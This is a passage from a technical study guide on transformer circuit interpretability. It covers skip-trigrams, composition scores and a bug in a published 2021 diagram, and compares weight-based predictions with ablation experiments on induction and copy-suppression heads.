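The opposite error occurs with *R*, whose diagonal and eigenvalue score are both negative even though it copies exactly as well as the identity matrix. *R* is the identity with 2 subtracted from every entry, and this subtraction doesn't change the softmax's output. Subtracting each column's average before computing the eigenvalues corrects *R*'s score to 1, but it doesn't help with $P^T$, which still scores 1.

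The eigenvalues and the diagonal have the same sum, so these two measures tend to agree. But a few large entries can dominate that sum, and the top-1 score ignores size, so a lead of 0.001 counts the same as a lead of 10. Elhage and colleagues found none of these measures fully satisfactory, but they kept the eigenvalues because the results matched what they saw when they inspected the weights by hand.

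### Three-token patterns in a one-layer model

Elhage and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 of which were mainly copying by the eigenvalue measure. They searched both full circuits for large entries to find out what the heads copy and when. Layer normalisation causes little difficulty here, because in a one-layer model one can apply it to the embeddings in advance.

Large entries in both circuits together give a pattern of three tokens, called a skip-trigram: a source token somewhere earlier in the text, the current token as the destination, and an output token that becomes more likely to come next. In "keep … in mind", the source is "keep", the destination is "in" and the output is "mind".

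Most of the patterns shown involve copying. For example, if "lambda" has appeared earlier in a text, it becomes more likely after a dollar sign and a backslash, which is how the Greek letter is introduced in the typesetting language LaTeX. The query-key matrix limits this copying to plausible places, because it makes the current token attend mainly to tokens that could come next.

Some heads also complete words that the tokenizer sometimes splits in two. After the fragment "R", such a head attends to an earlier "Ralph" and predicts "alph". This resembles induction but needs only one layer, because the earlier "Ralph" is a single token.

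Other patterns look like nonsense at first. One has "Israel" as its source, "K" as its destination and "nes" as its output, which makes sense only if you know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling patterns into a search engine and checking its autocomplete suggestions.

Elhage and colleagues caution that query-key scores for different destination tokens aren't comparable, though many of their examples fix a source token and list the destinations with the highest scores. Suppose the destination "in" has a score of 6 with every source token, including "keep", while "at" has a score of 4 with "keep" and 0 with the rest. Ranking destinations for "keep" puts "in" first, even though "in" spreads its attention evenly and "at" strongly prefers "keep". Subtracting each destination's average score would fix this example, but Elhage and colleagues see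 no clearly right way to normalise the scores.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares the result to having the weights of a giant linear regression. How the model works is no longer a mystery, but the weights have far too many entries for anyone to keep in mind.

### Why "keep in mind" leads to "keep at mind"

The expanded weights also show errors that would be hard to explain from the model's output. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues trace this to the split between the two circuits. For source *a*, destination *b* and output *c*, the head's effect has the form

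$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$$

where $f_1$ is the attention and $f_2$ is the full OV circuit. No factor contains both the destination and the output.

Suppose "in" gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.8 and "at" gives it 0.6. Let full attention to "keep" add 5 to the logit of "mind" and 4 to the logit of "bay". The head then adds these amounts:

| Destination | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
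| "in" | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| "at" | 3.0 | 2.4 |

After "at", the wrong word gets more support than the right one. The direct path can compensate by raising support for "bay" after "at", but it will do so whether or not "keep" appeared earlier in the text.

A second head in the same layer solves the problem. One head can attend to "keep" only from "in" and raise "mind", while the other attends to it only from "at" and raises "bay". For a fixed source, one head's table has rank 1, because each row is a multiple of the same two numbers. A table that supports only the correct pairs has rank 2, so it needs two heads. A model with 12 heads doesn't have enough to use one for every phrase of this kind, and Elhage and colleagues think the errors are probably worth accepting. They often found such errors but didn't measure how much the errors add to the model's loss.

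*See the circuit, then prove it*, a study guide to a lesson from the AI safety course ARENA, instead attributes the error to heads in the same layer being unable to use one another's output. According to the guide, this lets the query-key side select one source while the output-value side carries the wrong content. But in this example the head selects the right source both times, and the remedy is a second head rather than a second layer.

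### How sources and heads interact

The two full circuits cover every possible combination of tokens, including ones that no test text contains, so Elhage and colleagues could find "keep … at mind" without waiting for a model to write it. But a student can't tell from the weights how often a combination occurs, if at all.

A list of three-token patterns also leaves out the competition between sources. Take a one-layer model that has to predict T or F after three letters. The right answers are T after "A C Q" and "B D Q", and F after "A D Q" and "B C Q". No single earlier letter helps, since each one leads to T half the time. Two heads can still solve the task, with these attention scores from Q and these effects on the output:

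| | Score 10 | Score 5 | Score 0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | B | C, D | A, Q | C raises T, D raises F |
| Head 2 | A | C, D | B, Q | C raises F, D raises T |

In "A C Q", head 1 gives C about 99 per cent of its attention and raises T. Head 2 attends almost entirely to A, which has no effect on the output. In "B C Q", B takes up head 1's attention, so head 2 determines the answer by raising F.

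The weights show two patterns that involve C, "C … Q T" in head 1 and "C … Q F" in head 2, with equal scores and equal effects. C has a strong effect in both texts, even though the two patterns seem to cancel, and the direction of that effect depends on whether the text also contains A or B. The scores of A and B are in the weights too, so a student who runs the softmax over all the sources gets the right answer. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attention depends on every token up to the destination.

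Something similar happens in trained models. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) describes a one-layer model with two heads and no MLP layer that learned to do a symbolic version of a known language-model test perfectly. In one example of the original test, a sentence sends John and Mary to a store and breaks off just before naming the person to whom Mary gave some milk. The model should continue with "John", the name that has appeared only once. The two heads took on different roles, so a student who read only one of them would miss part of the method.

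One head can also make another look unimportant. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have zero weight for a pattern simply because another head already handles it. Removing that other head and retraining the model might then change the first head's weights.

GPT-2 normalises the residual stream just before the unembedding, and the TransformerLens notebook shows that this adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's logit. The adjustment is about 1.3 higher for "John" than for "Mary", which makes "John" 3.7 times as likely if everything else is equal. The full OV circuit doesn't include this adjustment, so a head that raises the logit for "Mary" by 1 more than the logit for "John" may still leave "John" as the more likely name.

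For heads in later layers, the full OV circuit also leaves out whatever earlier layers wrote to the residual stream at the source position. The notebook highlights head 11 in GPT-2 Small's last layer for its high copying score, but eleven blocks have added their output to the stream before that layer.

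## Measuring composition from weights, and a published error

To interpret a head in a later layer, a student has to know which earlier heads it depends on. The virtual weights between two trained heads are almost never exactly zero, so the student has to compare their size with that of the weights between two unrelated heads. Elhage and colleagues measure this with a composition score, one number for each pair of heads and each kind of composition. The score takes one line of code to compute, but it is easy to misread, and their first published diagram of it was wrong.

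### The three scores

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A matrix with four 1s and zeros elsewhere has a norm of 2. For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the scores are

$$C_Q = \frac{\|(W_{QK}^2)^T W_{OV}^1\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^2\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^1\|_F}, \quad C_K = \frac{\|W_{QK}^2 W_{OV}^1\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^2\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^1\|_F}, \quad C_V = \frac{\|W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^2\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^1\|_F}$$

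$W_{QK}^2$ takes the destination on its left and the source on its right, so putting $W_{OV}^1$ on the right feeds head 1's output into the source side, which is K-composition. Transposing $W_{QK}^2$ swaps the two sides and gives Q-composition, so a student who forgets the transpose computes the K score twice. Because the formulas use the full products, scaling $W_Q$ up and $W_K$ down by the same factor doesn't change the result. Dividing by the norms also removes the effect of each matrix's overall size.

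The "A B C A" circuit, built for an exercise on the Transformer Circuits Thread, makes a good first test. $W_{OV}^1$ has four 1s, which copy dimensions 0–3 to 4–7, so its norm is 2. $W_{QK}^2$ has four 5s and a norm of 10. Their product also has four 5s, so

$$C_K = \frac{10}{10 \times 2} = 0.5$$

The other two products are zero, because neither head 2's query nor its value reads dimensions 4–7. So $C_Q$ and $C_V$ are both 0.

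### Why complete overlap scores 0.5

Head 2's keys read exactly the four dimensions that head 1 writes to. The overlap couldn't be more complete, yet the score is only 0.5. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives an identity that explains this:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

Here *l* runs over the singular directions that head 1 writes to, and $q_l$ is each direction's share of the squared norm of $W_{OV}^1$. Similarly, *k* and $p_k$ describe the directions that head 2 reads, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between two directions. In the hand-built circuit every share is 1/4. In four of the 16 pairs the two directions coincide, and in the other 12 they are perpendicular, so $C^2$ is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4.

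With *m* equal directions on each side, complete overlap gives a score of $1/\sqrt{m}$, which would be 0.125 for a GPT-2 Small head with 64 equal directions. A score of 1 is possible only when both matrices are rank one and share their single direction. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that head 2 reads half of what head 1 wrote.

### Subtracting chance

Two unrelated heads also overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues estimate how much by scoring random matrices of the same shapes, and subtract the average. Wang derives the chance level exactly. If one head's directions are rotated at random, the average of $C^2$ is $1/d_{model}$, whatever the singular values. This corresponds to a score of about 0.036 in GPT-2 Small and about 0.016 in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so raw scores from the two models aren't comparable.

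The hand-built circuit has only 12 dimensions, so chance is about 0.29. Subtracting chance leaves a K score of 0.21 and takes the other two scores from zero to −0.29. By Wang's formula for the spread of $C^2$ under random rotation, the K score is nearly nine standard deviations above chance and the other two are more than four below it. The zeros are informative too, because random heads in so small a space would almost certainly overlap.

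Two heads can be connected and still score no higher than chance. In the exercise with two heads that both attend to the previous token, the residual stream has 16 dimensions, and head 2 passes on one of the four dimensions that head 1 wrote. The product $W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1$ has a single 1, and the two matrices each have norm 2, so $C_V$ is 1/4. The chance level is $\sqrt{1/16}$, which is also 1/4. Subtracting the chance level therefore gives this pair a score of zero, even though the student has just connected the heads by hand.

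The trouble with trained models is that nearly every pair of heads differs from chance. Wang scored all 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers in GPT-2 Small. For K-composition, 55 per cent scored more than two standard deviations above chance and 34 per cent more than two below. For V-composition, the figures were 25 and 65 per cent, which fits the report by Elhage and colleagues that V-composition was rare in their small models. Before training, only 2–3 per cent of pairs were that far from chance on either side.

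A pair can thus score higher than random matrices and still be ordinary. To find the unusual pairs, Wang compares each one with others that have the same kind of composition and are the same number of layers apart. This keeps 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections, of which at most 5 per cent are expected to be false positives. The known previous-token head in layer 4 was the highest-scoring K-composition source for all five of the model's induction heads.

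### The error in the 2021 diagram

Elhage and colleagues diagrammed the composition between first-layer and second-layer heads in a two-layer model with several induction heads. The only significant composition the diagram showed was K-composition with one first-layer head, the previous-token head. Chris Olah later added a correction to the article. The error came from a library the team had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices.

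Such a library saves work by swapping factors, as in the eigenvalue shortcut from the previous section. The team's library used the same swap for the Frobenius norm. The swap preserves the trace, but it can change the norm, as two small matrices prove:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

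Both products have trace 0 and only zero eigenvalues, but the norm of *AB* is 0 and the norm of *BA* is 1. The Frobenius norm depends on the singular values, and Olah suggests that the error in the code likely came from applying to them a rule that holds for eigenvalues.

For K-composition, the library should have computed the first of these norms. It computed the second, or another cyclic reordering of the same four factors:

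$$\|(W_Q^2)^T W_K^2 W_O^1 W_V^1\|_F \qquad\qquad \|W_V^1 (W_Q^2)^T W_K^2 W_O^1\|_F$$

The reordering puts $W_V^1$ next to $(W_Q^2)^T$, so the result depends on whether head 2's query reads the same directions that head 1 copies from. (In the formula, head 1 reads from these directions, although the correction says it moved data "into" them.) Induction requires this match because an induction head compares the current token with a copied one. The faulty score therefore responded strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

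We can show the difference by breaking the hand-built circuit so that head 2's query reads dimensions 8–11, which are empty at that point, instead of 0–3. The correction says the error is in the numerator, so we keep the denominator at 20.

| Head 2's query reads | Correct K score | Faulty K score |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions 0–3 (original) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dimensions 8–11 (moved) | 0.5 | 0 |

Head 2's keys still read everything head 1 wrote, so the correct score stays the same. In the faulty version, $W_V^1 (W_Q^2)^T$ is now zero, so the whole product is zero. A student who tested the library only on the original circuit would have gotten the right answer and missed the bug. Comparing the library's output with ordinary matrix multiplication on a few small random matrices would have exposed the bug.

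In the V-composition score, the same mistake puts $W_V^1$ next to $W_O^2$. The score then tests whether the earlier head reads what the later head writes, which can't happen in a single pass through the model. For the two heads that pass on one dimension, the faulty V score is 0 instead of 0.25.

A shortcut for the norm does exist. The squared norm of a matrix *M* is the trace of $M^T M$, and one may reorder the factors inside that trace. With $X = W_K^2 W_O^1$, Wang's version for K-composition is

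$$\|W_{QK}^2 W_{OV}^1\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(X^T\, W_Q^2 (W_Q^2)^T\, X\, W_V^1 (W_V^1)^T\big)$$

For the hand-built circuit, this trace is 100 with either query, which gives the correct norm of 10. In GPT-2 Small, each matrix in the trace is only 64 × 64 once *X* and the two inner products are multiplied out. Wang reports computing all three scores for every pair of heads in that model in 0.1 seconds on one graphics card.

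### What the correction changed

The error affected only one diagram. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the account of Elhage and colleagues, who had already suspected that some induction heads match more than one token of context. But it means the model was more complex than the "minimal" circuit that students build.

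The article's main text still says the model has significant K-composition "only with one layer 0 head". A notice above the diagram points to the correction much further down, and a reader who skips it will learn the older result.

The error also slightly weakens another check. Elhage and colleagues noticed the induction heads through their K-composition, then found that the matrix matching tokens across the two layers had mostly positive eigenvalues, as induction requires. They argue that this isn't circular because a large score doesn't make eigenvalues positive, which is also true of the faulty score. But the faulty score already favored heads whose queries matched what the previous-token head copied, so the two tests had more in common than Elhage and colleagues knew at the time.

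### Narrow and broad channels

Even when it is calculated correctly, the score can miss known connections. *Talking Heads* tested it on pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier experiments had linked. In the test with John and Mary, for example, "inhibition" heads steer a later "mover" head away from the name that has already appeared twice. The linked pairs didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

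The remedy was to split a head's matrix into its singular components and score each one. A matrix of rank 64 is a sum of 64 rank-one matrices:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_l s_l\, u_l v_l^T$$

The component *l* reads the direction $v_l$, multiplies by $s_l$ and writes to the direction $u_l$. When paired with the mover head, one component of head 6 in layer 8, an inhibition head, scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. A head that detects repeated tokens had two such high-scoring components for V-composition with an inhibition head. Removing single components from the weights supported this interpretation in most of the inhibition heads.

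Wang's identity explains why splitting helps. The square of the full score is an average of the squared component scores, weighted by $q_l$, so one strong component disappears among 63 weak ones. The two hand-built examples show both possibilities:

| Pair of heads | Scores of head 1's components | Full score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A B C A", K-composition | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
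| One dimension passed on, V-composition | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the components clearly show a connection that can't be seen in the full score. Because the singular values are equal, the directions aren't unique, and a program may return different components for this row. Making head 1's four entries slightly unequal prevents that. In the first row, splitting the score into components doesn't help, because all four components carry part of the token.

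*Talking Heads* found the same contrast in GPT-2. Components stood out in its examples of Q- and V-composition, but not in K-composition between the previous-token head and an induction head. A plausible reason is that an inhibition head only has to signal which of two names to avoid, which takes one dimension, while a previous-token head has to pass on the identity of any token. This would also explain why Wang could pick out the previous-token head with full scores. A student looking for an induction circuit can start with the full score, and turn to components when the signal is likely to take few dimensions.

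### Ignoring the singular values

Another objection is that a few directions with large singular values can dominate the score, even if the two heads' other directions don't overlap. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) drops the singular values and compares only the subspaces. For K-composition, it takes the 64-dimensional subspace that $W_O^1$ can write to and the 64-dimensional subspace that $W_K^2$ reads, and adds up the squared cosines of the principal angles between them. The result ranges from 0 to 64. If every angle is either 0 or 90 degrees, it equals the number of dimensions the subspaces share.

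This is easier to interpret. The "A B C A" circuit gets 4 out of 4 for K-composition instead of 0.5. Scores still need to be compared with chance. Two random heads in GPT-2 Small would get about 5.3 out of 64, and the pair that passes on one dimension gets 1, which is again exactly its chance level.

The two measures agree on most pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent of either measure, which are the ones a researcher would look at first, the correlation falls to between −0.25 and 0.19.

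To decide between them, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the 36 heads they had labelled for the John-and-Mary test and checked how near the top each measure ranked them. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking should score about 0.25, because 36 of the 144 heads are labelled. The composition score averaged 0.265 and the projection kernel 0.395. The gap was smaller for K-composition alone, where the composition score got 0.352 and the projection kernel 0.451. For V-composition, three other similarity measures did better than both. The test counts any strong connection between unlabelled heads as a mistake, even though those heads may have other functions.

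Dropping the singular values also has a drawback, because the kernel uses $W_K^2$ without $W_Q^2$. Wang points out that a head's keys may read a direction that its queries rarely match. Such a direction has little effect on attention, and the composition score gives it little weight, but a measure based on $W_K$ alone counts it in full.

Two other papers use singular directions differently. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reduces the later head's query-key matrix to its main pair of singular directions and measures how closely an earlier head's output lines up with the key-side direction. It first multiplies that output by a matrix that accounts for the layers in between, whereas the original score covers only the direct connection. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) studies a single head. In its account, information passes between two tokens if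 together they match a pair of singular directions of $W_{QK}$ and also activate an input direction of $W_{OV}$, all with large singular values. Unlike a composition score, this description takes the tokens into account.

### A channel that may carry nothing

Wang describes the scores as a map of "potential connectivity, not traffic". The broken circuit from the table of correct and faulty scores illustrates this. Its correct K score is 0.5, but head 2's query reads empty dimensions, so all its attention scores are 0 and it spreads its attention evenly, regardless of what head 1 wrote.

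The score also does not depend on how strong the match is. Changing the 5s in the original $W_K^2$ to 0.05 leaves the K score at 0.5, but it reduces the share of head 2's attention that B gets at the last A from 98 per cent to 26 per cent. An even split would give B 25 per cent.

The three formulas also omit head 1's query-key matrix. If head 1 attended to the current token instead of the previous one, all three scores would stay the same, but the circuit could no longer perform induction. A student therefore can't identify an induction circuit from a high K score without also checking where head 1 attends.

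Composition scores also depend on how the weights are prepared, so two students can get different rankings from the same model. Wang folds the fixed part of layer normalisation into the matrices before scoring them, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this kind of preprocessing changes the scores substantially.

A low score is only weak evidence against a connection, as the one-dimension example shows. The score also measures only the direct path between two heads. If an MLP layer reads what head 1 wrote and writes something new that head 2 uses, head 2 can depend on head 1 even when their score is zero.

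## Checking the matrices by running the model

Students can check whether a head does what its weights suggest by running the model on text that should trigger the behavior. They can also use ablation, removing part of the computation and measuring what gets worse. Researchers have run both tests on induction heads and a few others, and the results don't always match what the weights suggest.

### Repeated random tokens

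The standard test for an induction head runs the model on a start token followed by two copies of the same block of, say, 50 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues had first looked at their two-layer model on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where the induction heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next. But a simpler head, which attends to any earlier token likely to follow the current one, could produce much the same pattern. After "Mrs", it would also find "Dursley", without matching "Mrs" to an earlier "Mrs". In a random block, every token is equally likely to come next, so only the first copy can help predict the second.

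The effect on the loss can be very large. With GPT-2's vocabulary, no method can get the average loss on the first copy below ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats, but the loss on the second copy could fall almost to zero.

At each token of the second copy, an induction head should attend to the position just after that token's first occurrence. With a block of 50 tokens, this is always 49 positions back, so the attention plot shows a stripe parallel to the diagonal. A head that attends to the first occurrence itself produces a stripe 50 positions back. During the first copy, an induction head has nothing to match and should attend to the start token. Students should also vary the block length, because a head that always attends 49 positions back would otherwise pass the test. In Elhage and colleagues' version, which repeats the block twice, the induction heads behaved as predicted.

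*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Prefix matching depends on the query-key matrix and copying on the output-value matrix, so an attention plot can show prefix matching but not copying.

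The definition doesn't specify how the head finds its target, so it covers both K-composition and pointer arithmetic. Olsson and colleagues chose this definition because weights are much harder to analyze in models with MLP layers. It also doesn't limit what else a head can do. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that helped translate between English, French and German scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens, but only 0.20 for copying.

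### Heads that rest on the first token

When an induction head finds no match, its attention plot has a bright first column, even though the head moves almost no information. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the source's value vector. Suppose a destination gives the start token 0.9 of its attention and "Dursley" 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.05 and 2. The value-weighted entries are 0.045 and 0.2, so "Dursley" is now brighter.

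The length of a value vector depends partly on how $W_{OV}$ is split into $W_V$ and $W_O$. Scaling up one value dimension in $W_V$ and scaling it back down by the same factor in $W_O$ can change which source looks brightest without changing the head's output. The length of the full message, $W_{OV} x_j$, doesn't depend on this split.

### Positive eigenvalues on both sides

An induction head needs an output-value circuit that copies tokens and a query-key term that matches the current token with the token before each source position. Elhage and colleagues scored every head in their two-layer model for both properties, using the share of positive eigenvalues, and plotted one score against the other. All the induction heads were in the corner where both scores are high.

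The hand-built "A B C A" circuit shows why this doesn't just repeat the K-composition score that first drew attention to these heads. The matrix that compares tokens across the circuit's two layers is 5 times the identity. Changing it to −5 times the identity leaves the K-composition score at 0.5 but makes every eigenvalue negative, and the head attends away from the token it should attend to. If the matrix instead matches each of the four tokens with the next one in the vocabulary, its eigenvalues are 5, 5*i*, −5 and −5*i*, so the eigenvalue score is 0, while the K-composition score is still 0.5.

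The faulty version of the score overlapped more with the eigenvalue test than the other version did. Neither version involves the later head's output-value circuit, so that circuit's positive eigenvalues are separate evidence.

Olsson and colleagues compared weights with behavior more broadly, across the heads of their small attention-only models. Copying scores measured on random tokens correlated well with output-value eigenvalues, and prefix-matching scores correlated well with a query-key measure. The query-key measure depends on the model's behavior as well as its weights, because they first ran the model on a text to see how strongly each earlier head attends to the previous token, then used the results to weight the corresponding matrices.

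Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the explanation more directly in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. He and his colleagues trained their own two-layer models and replaced each head's attention with the pattern the explanation predicts. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference caused by ablating that head. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 per cent. Allowing for two-token matches recovered another 10 per cent, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained. This improvement supports the earlier suspicion that some induction heads match more than one token.

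### Removing virtual heads all at once

The composition scores had suggested that virtual heads matter little in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model. But 144 weak paths could still add up, so they measured the combined effect. A virtual head's contribution isn't stored anywhere in the running model, so there is no single vector to set to zero. They solved this by running the model several times:

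1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream instead. Only the direct path now reaches the logits.
3. Run it with the saved patterns again and save each head's new output, but add the output saved in run 2. The heads computed those outputs from embeddings alone, so the logits now include the direct path and the 24 paths through a single head.
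4. Do the same with the outputs saved in run 3. The second-layer heads computed these from a stream that included the first layer's output, so the 144 virtual heads are now included as well, and the model is complete.

A one-token text and a two-layer model with one head per layer are enough to check the method. Suppose the direct path contributes 1, head 1 writes twice what it reads, and head 2 writes three times what it reads. The full model then gives (1 + 2) × (1 + 3) = 12.

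| Run | Head 1 adds | Head 2 computes | Head 2 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 12 |

The two heads acting alone raise the total by 5 from run 2 to run 3. The virtual head then raises it by 6. In the real experiment, the researchers compared losses instead of totals.

Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads had only a small effect on the loss. Of the single-head paths, the ones through the second layer mattered most. They concluded that anyone studying this model should start with the direct path and the individual heads.

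Freezing the attention patterns limits the test to V-composition. If the program recomputed the patterns in run 2, the induction heads would lose the information they need for matching, and the loss would also reflect the missing K-composition. But the frozen patterns already include the previous-token head's effect on matching, so the method counts induction as the work of a single second-layer head. A student could easily conclude that the two layers hardly interact, even though induction, the model's most important circuit, depends on both.

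### Removing induction heads

Olsson and colleagues asked how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. This drop was less than 0.15 nats early in training, then rose to about 0.4 nats over a short period in which induction heads also formed.

Two things can happen together without one causing the other, so the researchers also intervened on the models. One-layer models normally gain little in-context learning, but those with the "smeared key" described earlier did gain it. The researchers then made more than 50,000 ablations, removing heads one at a time at many points in training, in models with up to six layers. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

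The main results use a "pattern-preserving" ablation, which sets a head's output to zero but keeps the attention patterns from a normal run. This choice affects which heads look important. In the hand-built circuit, removing the previous-token head this way has no effect on the prediction, because the second head's attention stays on B. A full ablation sets all the second head's scores to zero, which reduces B's share of the attention from 98 per cent to 25 per cent. A student who used only the pattern-preserving ablation would conclude that the previous-token head does nothing.

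Removing most of the other heads increased the measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from the earlier text or by other means. When an ablation damages the other means, the earlier text makes a bigger difference, so the measure can rise even as the model gets worse.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents conclusive evidence only for small attention-only models. For small models with MLP layers, it describes the evidence that induction heads provide most of the in-context learning as suggestive. It reports no ablations for its larger models, where the evidence is mainly correlational.

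Later work has extended the ablations to larger open models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three models and tested them on artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

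*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) also removed the MLP layer next to the strongest induction head, as a comparison. In a model with 70 million parameters, removing the head lowered a copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP layer lowered it by 2.16. So a large drop shows that the model needs the removed component, but not that attention does most of the copying.

The effect of removing a head also depends on the task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. In all three models tested, removing function-vector heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads on tasks taught through a few examples. For predicting later tokens, which is closer to what Olsson and colleagues measured, induction heads came to matter more in two of the models.

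### Holding part of the circuit fixed during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why induction heads form so suddenly, which an ablation on a finished model can't explain. They fixed parts of the computation at their ideal values throughout training, a method they call clamping. Their models had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Each sequence showed two images of characters, each followed by its label, then one of the characters again, as in "A 0 B 1 A". The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to look up the answer in the sequence.

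At first, the model learned only to choose between the two labels present, which gave it about 50 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent. The table shows how the loss fell when the researchers clamped different parts.

| Clamped part | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention of one first-layer head | Much the same |
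| The first layer's whole contribution | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The whole matching process | Smooth, with no plateau |
| The first layer's contribution and copying | Nearly smooth |

The plateau almost disappears when the model has only one part left to learn. Singh and colleagues used this result to identify the three parts mentioned earlier: the first layer, query-key matching and copying. Most earlier work had treated copying as easy and concentrated on matching.

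Using more kinds of character slowed the learning of query-key matching but not of output-value copying, and using more labels did the reverse. Each change delayed the drop in the full model's loss, so the loss curve couldn't show which side was responsible.

Singh and colleagues clamped activations because fixing the weights gave misleading results. When they used a trained first layer from another model, how fast the second layer learned depended heavily on whether the two models had started from the same random weights. Models that started from different weights used different directions in the residual stream for the same information. Even a perfect previous-token head is therefore of little use to a later head until the later head learns which directions to read.

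They also found that ordinary ablations can understate what a head can do, because other heads can make up for its loss. Removing the strongest induction head from the finished model lowered accuracy by only about 1 per cent, and removing any other head barely changed it. But when they kept the strongest head and turned off the other seven in its layer, accuracy was still around 98 per cent. Students should therefore also test a head with the others in its layer turned off.

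Anthropic's 2021 work found that virtual heads had a small effect, but Singh and colleagues saw noticeable V-composition. So the small effect isn't a general rule, even for two-layer attention-only models.

### A head that suppresses copies

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed comparison of weights and behavior in a single head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (counting from zero). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

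On repeated random tokens, this head had the strongest negative induction score in GPT-2 Small. Like an induction head, it attends to the token that would continue the pattern, but it lowers that token's logit, so the attention plot alone isn't enough to tell the two kinds of head apart.

The weight analysis needed two changes to the usual full circuits. Much of GPT-2's information about a token comes from its first MLP layer, so McDougall and colleagues used that layer's output in place of the embedding. They used the unembedding vectors for the query side of the query-key circuit because the head should respond to the token the model is about to predict, not the one it has just read. They then tested both circuits against real web text.

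| | From the weights | From running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Output-value side: lowers the token it attends to | For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the 10 that fall most | True of the source token in 78.24% of cases with strong attention |
| Query-key side: attends to the predicted token | For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token gets the highest score | Attention recomputed from the predicted-token directions alone recovers 25% of the head's effect |

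The two figures are close on the output-value side but far apart on the query-key side, although there they measure different things. Given a clean input that stands for one predicted token, the head nearly always picks out the right source. In a real text, the query also contains other information that strongly affects the head's attention, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what that information represents. They raised the 25 per cent figure to 61 per cent by including related words, such as plurals, and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

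Their main result comes from a less strict test. They kept the head's real attention weights, but only for the 5 per cent of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these they kept only the part of the output that lowers the token's own logit. They replaced everything else with average values, and 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's output probabilities remained, though only 45 per cent remained when measured by the absolute change in loss. Keeping just one half of the mechanism also preserved more than 50 per cent of the effect for many other heads, so only the combined test is much evidence about this head.

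### When other heads compensate

Copy suppression can hide the importance of other heads. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of "John", and the suppression head responds by subtracting 2. If we remove the first head, the suppression head also stops subtracting 2, so the logit falls by only 1 and the first head looks a third as important as it is.

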